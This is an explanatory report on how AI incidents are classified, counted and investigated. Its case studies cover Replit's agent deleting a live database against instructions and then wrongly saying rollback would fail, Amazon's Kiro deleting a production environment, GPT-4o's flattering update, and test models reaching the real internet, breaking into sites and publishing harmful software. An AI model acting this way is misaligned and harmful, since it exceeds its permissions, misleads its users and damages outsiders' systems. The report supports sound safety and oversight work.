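The labeller marks each label "known" or "potential" and links it to the passages that support it. In Pittaras and McGregor's example, Facebook's translation software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and the Israeli police arrested him. The software's goal is plainly translation, and its method is fairly clear because one article mentioned neural networks. Nobody outside Facebook had examined the system, so the proposed causes, biased data and too little training data, come from what experts know about translating Arabic dialects and from earlier translation failures.

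Pittaras and McGregor first tried the taxonomy on 41 incidents. They gave each incident an average of 3.78 technical causes, so a report form should have space for more than one. Just over half of all labels (51.32%) were "potential", meaning they were educated guesses. Since goals are nearly always known, the proportion of guesses among the causes was probably higher. If labellers consult earlier guesses to make new ones, an early mistake could spread through the database and look like a pattern.

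GMF covers only technical causes, so it has no natural category for a manager skipping a review or an operator lacking training. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives later.

The MIT causal taxonomy is much coarser. It classifies each case by entity (a human or an AI), intent (intentional or unintentional) and timing (before or after deployment), with an "other" option for each. It was designed to classify risks, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative now uses it in its AI Incident Tracker. The tracker currently labels about half of all incidents as intentional and only 2% as pre-deployment.

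Some of the other half are classed as "other" rather than unintentional. An incident can also be intentional without an attacker. The taxonomy counts an outcome as intentional if someone expected it while pursuing a goal, so a firm that knowingly used a biased hiring tool to save money would qualify. The early sample in which 72 of 100 incidents were accidents used the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, which defines an accident as harm that arose because the system behaved in an unexpected way. Some of the difference between the two results therefore comes from the definitions, though the large number of deepfake scams must account for much of it.

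The 2% figure depends partly on how labellers classify tests of models already on sale, since such tests could reasonably go in either category.

### Taxonomies that ask what harm

CSET's harm framework separates tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm involves an observable injury, loss or damage. Intangible harm usually can't be observed directly and often depends on social norms, as with many rights violations. The framework also distinguishes harm that has happened from harm that may happen.

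The distinction between harm that occurred and harm that was only possible helps most when the harm is tangible. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, found it inherently difficult to tell whether an intangible harm had definitely occurred. A count of broken bones may therefore be much more reliable than a count of damaged reputations, even if both appear in the same chart.

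The MIT domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Sidhu and colleagues group it with the harm taxonomies, which is only partly right, because the two largest domains in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, "malicious actors" and "AI system safety, failures, & limitations", describe where harm comes from rather than what it consists of. An earlier version of the tracker put 35% of incidents in the first and 22% in the second. For 2025 alone, malicious actors accounted for 57%. Of the 426 incidents in that domain, 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

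The domain taxonomy is useful to a reader interested in honest errors because it filters out most of the fraud. But the second domain does not include every honest error. For example, an algorithm that unintentionally discriminates against some applicants would go in a different domain.

### One deleted database, three sets of labels

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, the agent deleted the application's live database after he had told it to make no more changes. It then told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier saved state, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

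No attacker was involved, and the public knows more about this case than about most. Two careful labellers could still disagree about it:

| Taxonomy | One labeller | Another labeller |
|---|---|---|
| GMF (cause of failure) | The model failed to follow an instruction: "potential" | The agent could write to live data during development: "known" |
| MIT causal | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | Human, unintentional, post-deployment |
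| CSET harm | Tangible harm: the data was gone until the rollback | Near miss: the rollback prevented a lasting loss |

GMF can record both answers, since its tags are open and an incident may have several causes. Labellers would disagree mainly about how confident to be. Masad's announcement makes it fairly certain that the separation was missing, but outsiders can only guess why the model ignored an instruction.

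The MIT causal taxonomy requires a labeller to choose whether the AI or a human caused the deletion. "AI" is the natural answer because the agent carried it out, but a labeller looking for something to fix might well choose "human", because people had decided to let the agent reach a live database. Intent is easier to label, because nobody wanted the data gone. Timing is also easier, as long as the labeller remembers that the AI system in question is Replit's agent, which was already on the market, and not Lemkin's unfinished application.

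Under CSET's framework, the disagreement is about what counts as a loss. Lemkin lost time and, for a while, the data. But a comparison of the database before and after the episode would show little damage. The "near miss" label seems too generous, since the data came back only because Lemkin ignored what the agent had told him.

Someone filling in the OECD's form could also be tempted to tick "human error" and stop there. Perset and colleagues divide human error into developer, operator and user error. Replit had built a product that let an agent change live data during development. Lemkin, who was both operator and user, had let the agent work on a database he cared about. "Human error" covers both decisions, but they have different remedies. Replit could protect all its customers by separating the development and live databases, whereas a warning to Lemkin would protect only him.

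The label also hides what the agent did. The OECD describes both developer and operator error as cases where the AI may have functioned as intended. An agent that ignores an instruction and then gives false information about the backup has not functioned as intended. The form allows several answers, so a careful reporter could also tick "direct cause" and explain the rest in the text. But a researcher who later counts the ticks would still not learn which human made the error, or what made it so easy to make.

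### How far labellers agree

Researchers have rarely measured how often labellers agree. Two people independently classified every incident in CSET's early sample, and others then reviewed their work. CSET repeatedly refined the definitions and examples for its later harm framework to reduce variation between labellers. Paeth and colleagues report, without giving a figure, that this reduced the differences but did not eliminate them, partly because labellers bring their own cultural and personal experience.

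The MIT AI Risk Initiative compares its language model with experts, as described above, but has left the details to a forthcoming article. Performance "about as good as two experts" could be excellent or mediocre, depending on how well the experts agree with each other.

Chen and colleagues measured near-perfect agreement between labellers at Microsoft, which is the best figure available, but those labellers had engineers' notes on what had broken and how it was fixed. Labellers who work from a news article have much less information. Some of their disagreement is probably due to missing facts, which better categories won't supply.

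Human labelling is also slow. Labelling an incident with GMF took 20 to 30 minutes while the labels were still being developed, and about three to five minutes when suitable labels already existed. By 2024, the AI Incident Database had more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had CSET harm labels and 188 had GMF labels. A language model can label the whole database, as MIT's does, but it may make systematic errors that a few spot checks would miss.

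Categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy of AI methods that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Adding categories solves this but makes new figures harder to compare with older ones. Keeping the original text of each report at least allows someone to relabel it.

### One incident or many?

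Counting incidents requires deciding where one ends and the next begins. Paeth and colleagues, several of whom edit the AI Incident Database, describe cases where this is very hard.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm first affected decisions. It is also unclear when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The database has one record for the whole scandal, but each family's case could reasonably count as a separate incident.

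Repeated failures raise a similar problem. A chatbot with millions of users can make the same mistake thousands of times, and few of those mistakes will get their own news story. Reports on car crashes sometimes group many accidents together without enough detail to separate them. The editors propose calling an event a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as an incident already on record. They can attach variants to the original incident without writing a full new entry for each.

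Variants work well if the causes are known, but the causes are often unknown. Two cars of the same model might brake suddenly for different reasons, and a news report may not reveal the difference. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to the database from facts that nobody can obtain, for example because a log no longer exists. They expect some gaps to remain even if reporting is compulsory.

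Harm to society as a whole is even harder to classify. YouTube's recommendations reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election result, but it's difficult to name one person whom this harmed. In 2024 the editors recorded such cases as incidents, whereas their 2026 guide treats a pattern without identifiable events as an "issue". A drop in incidents of this kind could therefore result from the change in rules.

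What should count as one incident depends on what the count is for. If Replit's agent had deleted ten customers' databases for the same reason, an engineer fixing the flaw would need one detailed record of it, while someone estimating the agent's risk would need all ten incidents and the number of customers who used the agent. A form can serve both if it has separate fields for the flaw, the number of events and the number of people affected. The Commission's arrangements for general-purpose models go some way towards this. According to act legal, companies may group similar incidents as long as they meet the deadline for the earliest one. Grouping saves paperwork, but regulators should still require companies to state the number of events in each group.

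### Matching reports automatically

Editors also have to work out whether a new report describes an incident already in the database. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could help, using 3,805 reports on 815 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

Russo and colleagues' software joins the title and text of a report and converts them into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their meaning. It does the same for every incident on record, then ranks the incidents by how closely their embeddings match the report's, and an editor can look at the top few. Russo and colleagues trained the models on three quarters of the reports, tuned them on an eighth, and tested them on the last eighth (475 reports).

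| Method | Correct incident in the top three |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 58.4% |
| Best embedding model, titles only | 77.2% |
| Best embedding model, titles and text | 98.2% |

The correct incident was usually ranked first, and the best model was small enough to run on an ordinary desktop computer. Long and short reports worked about equally well. In a separate test, Russo and colleagues trained the model on larger and larger sets of reports, added in date order. The top-three score was 92.1% with the smallest set, fell to 88.3% at an intermediate size, and reached 95.3% with the largest. They describe the improvement as consistent and do not explain the drop.

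The 98.2% is impressive, but the test was easier than the editors' task. Every report in it belonged to an incident that was already on record, so the software never had to recognise a new one. Incidents averaged nearly five reports each, so the software had probably also seen other reports of the same incident during training. Given a report of a new incident, it would still produce a ranked list of old ones, and an editor would have to notice that none of them fits. Russo and colleagues have not yet tried the software in the editors' daily work.

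Similar wording can also mislead, because two customers whose agents each deleted a database would file nearly identical reports of separate events. The software learned from the editors' past decisions about which reports belong together, so it can help them apply those decisions faster. The editors still have to decide whether the second deletion is a new incident, a variant or a duplicate.

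## How are causes found when nobody attacked the system?

A label on an incident report records what somebody thought had gone wrong, often within days of the event. Checking that judgment takes an investigation. Investigators can start by tracing the attacker's actions if there was an attacker, but for an honest error they have to work out how several ordinary decisions, most of which looked sensible at the time, combined to cause harm.

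### The trouble with root causes

Regulators often ask for a root cause. A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models required a "root cause analysis" of serious incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) pointed out that the EU had not yet described how to do one.

The best-known technique is the "five whys", which comes from Toyota. The investigator asks why the failure happened, then asks why of each answer, for about five rounds. In the Replit case, asking why the agent could change the live database leads to Replit's decisions about its product, while asking why it ignored an instruction leads to the model's training. Both explanations are correct, but an investigator who pursues one will probably never find the other. The questions also have no natural end, so people tend to stop at a cause they know how to fix.

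Belief in a single root cause can lead people to remove other protections. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed the root cause of the bug it was meant to address. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which then reached users.

### Four methods from other fields

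**Fault trees** start with the harm and work backwards. Engineers at Bell Labs devised them in the early 1960s to check the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the harm at the top and asks which events could produce it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events any one of which is enough. The analyst repeats this for each event until the events are simple enough to assign probabilities to.

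For the Replit case, the harm at the top might be "live data lost for good". That requires a deletion and a failed recovery. The deletion requires a destructive command and permission to run it on live data. If the events under an AND gate are independent, their probabilities multiply. Suppose an agent issues a destructive command in one session in 1,000, always has permission, and recovery fails one time in 50. Then one session in 50,000 ends in permanent loss, and removing the permission would reduce that to zero.

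Multiplying the probabilities in a fault tree assumes that the failures are independent, which is a weak point of the method. The same Replit agent deleted the data and gave wrong advice about recovering it, so the true risk was higher than the multiplication suggests. A fault tree also includes only the failures that somebody thought of. It records each failure as having either happened or not, which suits a valve better than a gradual change, such as a chatbot becoming more flattering.

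**The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System** (HFACS) looks at people instead of components. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann published it in 2000 for aviation accidents. It has four levels, and the investigator looks for causes at each of them:

- *Unsafe acts*: what did the person at the controls do wrong, and was it a slip, a bad decision or a broken rule?
- *Preconditions for unsafe acts*: was the person tired, poorly trained or working with confusing equipment?
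- *Unsafe supervision*: did a supervisor plan an unsuitable operation, or leave a known problem uncorrected?
- *Organisational influences*: did budgets, procedures or the culture of the organisation make the supervision worse?

HFACS is good at stopping an investigation from ending with the pilot, but it works less well for machines. Its bottom level was meant for humans, so it is unclear whether the unsafe act in the Replit case was Lemkin's or the agent's, and a compiler fault has no natural place. Sorting causes into levels also does not show how they affected each other.

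**Systems-theoretic analysis** looks for causes in the interactions between a system's parts. In STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, accidents happen because nothing enforced the limits that would have kept the system safe, even though every part may have worked as designed. STAMP treats people, programs and managers as "controllers". Each gives commands, receives feedback and has a model of what it controls, which may be wrong.

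CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies this model to a past accident. The investigator collects the facts, draws a diagram of who controlled what, and asks why each controller's actions seemed right at the time. The investigator then looks for problems that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or a gradual change in working habits, and finally makes recommendations. In the Replit case, Lemkin controlled the agent by typing instructions, and the agent controlled the database. Nothing enforced his order to stop making changes. His information about the backup also came from the agent that had just deleted the data, a problem that a fault tree could easily miss.

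CAST takes a lot of time, and it depends on interviews with people who may not want to talk. It also gives no probabilities, so a firm can end up with a long list of recommendations and little idea of which matter most.

**Blameless reviews** are quicker, and software companies use them routinely. John Allspaw popularised the idea in 2012 while at Etsy, an online marketplace, and Google's engineers later described their own version in a widely read handbook. The people involved write a timeline of what each of them saw and did. They ask why each action made sense given what the person knew at the time, then agree on repairs and who is responsible for each one. The person who made the mistake usually knows the most about how it happened, and is likely to share less if they might be punished.

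These reviews tend to produce technical repairs, because the engineers involved can fix a script or an alarm but usually can't overrule the executive who set the launch date. The company also decides where the inquiry stops and how much of it to publish.

### A framework for AI agents

Ezell and colleagues adapted the human-factors approach to AI agents. In their framework, system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, the last step before the incident.

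*System factors* stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include its training and feedback data, its learning methods, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and its scaffolding (the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools). If users reward agreeable answers over correct ones, the fault lies in the feedback. If a coding agent fails to fix a bug because its scaffolding passes only some of the error messages to the model, the model itself may be fine.

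*Contextual factors* are specific to the job. They cover how the task is defined and what tools and information are available. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer support agent that usually looks up a shopper's order history before giving advice. When a limit on requests blocks the lookup, the agent gives generic advice instead. Other contextual factors include vague instructions, outdated documents, and more access than the task needs.

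*Cognitive errors* are flaws in what the agent does with all this. Ezell and colleagues don't claim that agents think as people do. They use the term for observable faults, and divide these into observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. Their own example is a coding assistant that has to add payments through Stripe, a payment processor, to a web application. It could fail in four ways:

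- *Observation*: it overlooks an endpoint (an address where the application accepts requests) that already exists, and plans a duplicate.
- *Understanding*: it misunderstands what a subscription involves, so it doesn't write the code to bill customers automatically every month.
- *Decision-making*: it builds its own form for card details, although Stripe offers ready-made components that are more secure.
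- *Action execution*: it chooses a sound plan but leaves out adequate error handling.

The shop's owner might describe any of these as "the payments are broken", but the repairs differ. Better search of the existing code would help with the first, and a rule against handmade card forms would deal with the third.

Ezell and colleagues also mention a real case. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked an agent to connect to another computer on the network, then walked away and forgot about it. The agent changed the computer's system and left it unusable. The contextual factors included the agent's access and an instruction that didn't specify when to stop. Continuing past the request was a decision-making error. An investigator would need more than the conversation to find out whether the agent's scaffolding or training also made it more likely to continue.

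The framework matches each type of factor to the records that can reveal it:

| Factors | Useful records |
|---|---|
| System | System prompts, scaffolding logs, system documentation, change logs, the scaffolding code itself |
| Contextual | User prompts, web pages and other outside information, the tools' versions, permissions, state and errors |
| All three, including cognitive errors | Reasoning traces (the text a model writes while working out what to do), responses and actions, timestamps and identifiers |
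| Needed mainly to reconstruct the event | Exact version, settings, random seeds, access to the model |

An incident report should include redacted logs, the exact version of the model and basic facts about the tools. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the complete logs and give them to investigators on request. They also want a record of each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

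This scheme links user prompts only to contextual factors, which is odd because an investigator can hardly tell that an agent misread an instruction without seeing the instruction. A larger gap is that none of the framework's three categories covers organisational practices, although the human-factors methods behind it begin with them. Investigators can use it to identify excessive access as a factor, but not a manager's decision to approve that access. Sidhu and colleagues would fill this gap by also preserving organisational records, including those showing how staff could raise concerns.

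### Three bugs at Anthropic

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. The engineers found three overlapping bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models:

| | Routing error | Corrupted output | Compiler bug |
|---|---|---|---|
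| Began | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) |
| What happened | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | A misconfiguration made very unlikely tokens (pieces of words) probable | New code for choosing tokens triggered a hidden fault |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for four days, Sonnet 4 for nine | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 |
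| First fix or rollback | 4 September | 2 September | 4 September |

Anthropic published percentages only for the routing error. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how traffic was spread across servers unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", so someone who reached a wrong server was likely to return to it with the next message. An average over all requests hides the fact that a minority of users got bad answers repeatedly while most noticed nothing. The problem was much rarer on outside platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock.

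The corrupted output was easier to recognise. A few people who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, or code with obvious syntax errors.

The compiler bug had the longest history. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks from the likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its system on Google's chips sometimes dropped the most probable token, and engineers added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first. In August 2025, the engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround. This exposed another fault. A fast approximate search for the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. Anthropic switched to an exact search, which was slightly less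 efficient.

Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and releases to small groups of users, but none of these caught the bugs in time. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark score could stay about the same while individual answers got worse. Each bug also produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules also made diagnosis harder by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

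These bugs fit the framework's idea of a system factor, but none of its four kinds covers a routing error or a faulty compiler very well. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete, and infrastructure would be a sensible addition. CAST is better suited to analysing the missed connection on 29 August. The engineers controlling the traffic had no feedback about the quality of answers, so a harmful change looked routine to them.

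Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the systems customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints while preserving privacy. Its public status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident resolved on 17 September, although the routing fix was still being rolled out on Bedrock.

### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

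OpenAI's first explanation was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in a post on its community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). This is a reasonable one-line root cause, but OpenAI's longer review three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), shows how much it left out. Willison (2025), a software developer, had called the first post "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good outage postmortem.

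The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI had tested them separately, and each looked beneficial. One added a new training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company called this an early assessment.

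Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching related problems, but its pre-launch checks did not include a test for it. The company decided to launch based on the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

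The user trial was a weaker check than it appeared because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped push the model towards flattery. A flattering model should score well on these ratings. In fault-tree terms, training and testing had a common cause of failure, so the trial added much less protection than an independent test would have. The testers' impressions were vague but did not depend on users' ratings.

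Ezell and colleagues briefly discuss this update and treat it as a system factor, which explains why the model flattered people. HFACS better explains why OpenAI released the update. The decision to overrule the testers belongs under supervision, and the level above includes the release process, in which safety problems could block a launch but personality problems generally could not.

OpenAI's changes address that process. The company said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It added sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations. If OpenAI had stopped at its first explanation, it could have adjusted the feedback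 signal without giving testers' concerns any more weight in future launches.

### Kiro or user error?

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to Reuters' account of the story, carried by The Standard, engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes in mid-December 2025, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours.

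Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It described the outage as extremely limited. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, and only in one of 39 regions. No customer had contacted Amazon about it.

The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest. In its public rebuttal, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The newspaper's sources said that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. It is less clear whether there was a second outage, reportedly involving a different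 AI tool. Amazon first said that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the second incident affected only an internal system.

Applied to the December outage, the framework gives a more useful result than either "AI" or "user error":

| Possible factor | What is public | What would settle it |
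|---|---|---|
| Excessive access (contextual) | Amazon accepts that the role was misconfigured | The role's settings and their history |
| Unclear task (contextual) | Kiro had permission to make "certain changes" | The engineer's request |
| Poor choice of action (cognitive) | Kiro reportedly chose to delete and recreate the environment | Kiro's reasoning trace and commands |
| Missing approval (organisational, outside the framework) | No second person had to approve | The approval rules and the session's record |

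The first row strongly supports Amazon's reading. The permission was a hazard whether a person or an agent used it, and narrower access could have prevented the outage even if Kiro had made the same choice. After the outage, Amazon also made peer review mandatory for production access, which protects against careless people as well as careless agents. According to The Decoder, these repairs are hard to reconcile with a claim of simple user error. They do suggest that the organisation was at fault as well as the engineer, but they provide little information about Kiro.

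AI can contribute to an outage without being necessary for it, so Amazon's argument that the same thing could have happened with any tool doesn't rule out AI as a contributing factor. Most engineers would probably hesitate before deleting a live environment to make a change. If Kiro is more likely to go ahead, its involvement made the outage more likely. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is the right comparison, but outsiders would need the number of errors per change, with and without the tools, to check it.

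By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, so either the engineer approved the deletion or someone had changed the setting. Calling the incident "user error" also doesn't establish which happened. If the engineer approved the deletion, investigators should ask what Kiro displayed and whether the consequences were clear. If the setting had been changed, they should ask who could switch off the safeguard on a live system.

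The public collections have been too quick to blame the AI. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) fairly reports Amazon's denial, but the automated label beneath it lists "AI" as the main cause. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) attributes the outage to a malfunction and describes the changes as "unauthorized", although the Financial Times reported that the engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes. It also treats the loss of a cost-tracking service in one region as harm to critical infrastructure.

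A separate dispute in March 2026 shows how loosely companies can use the word "cause". After several outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that only one had involved AI tools, and that the cause of that outage was "unrelated to AI". In the same statement, it said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki. The outdated wiki was a contextual factor, and the tool's reliance on it was an error of understanding. Amazon may have meant that its systems should have limited the damage from any such mistake, which is true, but the wrong advice was still a contributing factor.

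Amazon's internal record may also have changed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises Financial Times reporting that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the review meeting. Fortune (2026) notes that CNBC had also seen the document. If only one incident involved AI, the deletion could have been an honest correction. But reviewers are less likely to investigate a suspected factor if it isn't listed when they begin.

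### What investigators can't recover

A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic's compiler bug was even less predictable because its behaviour also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but sensibly reversed the change there anyway.

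Failing to reproduce a rare fault is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. If a failure happens with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs, an investigator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Unlike aviation investigators, who can't repeat a crash, AI investigators can rerun a system thousands of times. They can also change one factor, such as a permission, and measure whether the failures become rarer. These tests are informative only if the model version, settings and tool state match the original event, which is why Ezell and colleagues want developers to preserve them.

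When an investigator asks an agent why it did something, the model generates a new answer that may be wrong, as Lemkin discovered when he asked about the backup. Reasoning traces are better evidence because the model writes them before it acts. They can contain false assumptions or openly stated plans to cheat. Fortune (2026) describes one pattern they might reveal, in which an agent reasons for too long without checking its surroundings and gives commands based on an outdated picture of the system. However, Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer, and an experiment in which penalising a model for thinking about cheating could teach it to hide the behaviour. Investigators should therefore trust the log of commands over the model's account of them.

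Complete logs contain private conversations, so companies have good reason not to keep them forever. In 2025, Anthropic's default was to store an organisation's inputs and outputs for 30 days, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. Under a 30-day limit, records of the first misrouted requests from 5 August would have expired around 4 September, the day the fix went out. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that the developer can extend when an investigation begins, with longer storage for riskier uses such as financial decisions. That seems a fair compromise, but it won't help if nobody notices the failure until the default period has passed.

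Outsiders usually have no logs. AWS wrote an internal report on the December outage but never shared it publicly, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so the rows in the table above remain open. Anthropic and OpenAI published far more, but no outsider can check their accounts against the original records. Ezell and colleagues had the same problem in their one full case study, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. From public information, they could not tell whether Copilot failed to recognise the malicious instructions or recognised them and complied anyway. A regulator could demand the evidence, but might lack the expertise to interpret it and might have to keep it confidential. Ezell and colleagues propose that regulators release part of the data or publish regular reports on trends, so that outsiders can also learn from the evidence.

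## How are errors in testing and training noticed and reported?

When a test or training run goes wrong, the developer usually has logs that outside investigators lack. But there is no customer to complain, so an error can persist for months unless someone at the company or its testing partner looks for it.

A model under test may harm outsiders if it reaches real systems, and a faulty test may give false assurance about a model that the developer then releases. Outsiders have some chance of noticing an intrusion, but they can rarely tell that a published test score is wrong, because it looks like any other score.

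### How Anthropic found its incidents

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. The main activity ran from 8 to 13 July 2026, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. One of OpenAI's monitors raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its own models were responsible. OpenAI wrote in its first post that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which may be true, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

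The behaviour behind the break-in emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months beforehand, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. In these tests, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic runs them before releasing a model to design suitable safeguards, and switches off the usual safeguards during the test to see what the model can do. Outside firms such as Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv, build some of the tests.

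Because of the misunderstanding described earlier, neither company knew that the machines were online, and Anthropic told the model in its prompt that they were offline. The prompt also didn't limit where the model could look for the data.

The review began on Thursday 23 July. Anthropic soon found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. It identified three incidents on 24 July, notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July, and published its account on 30 July.

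The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and the three incidents involved six of them. That is about one run in 23,500, but this rate is a poor measure of how dangerous the open connection was, because Anthropic did not say how many of the runs actually had internet access. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, where Claude gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another incident, Claude published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

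Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything, but the public software library where Claude had put the harmful software automatically removed it in less than an hour. The removal protected other users without revealing the error, because nobody seems to have connected the software with a test at Anthropic.

Anthropic said it could have found the problem sooner by validating every path to the internet before the tests, monitoring the tests live, and reading more of the transcripts or network logs. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In the spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It admits that this effort missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

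This search missed the January incident, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic found that incident while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to examine the incidents. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

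The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report begin only when a company knows about an incident, and that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale. Lawyers dispute whether those duties cover such tests, but voluntary reporting has the same problem, because a company that searches less thoroughly will have less to disclose.

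### One contractor, several customers

Irregular told OpenAI about a similar problem on 29 July, two days after Anthropic notified Irregular. OpenAI's models had also received a prompt that ruled out internet access, and a misconfiguration had again left the connection open. The fictional target's name again matched a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. Irregular found no impact beyond that site's data, according to OpenAI (2026), but its audit was still under way on 4 August.

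The dates suggest that Anthropic's notice led Irregular to check its other customers' tests, including Meta's. ComplexDiscovery reported that Irregular ran the environments involved in Meta's and Anthropic's disclosures and in the separate OpenAI incident.

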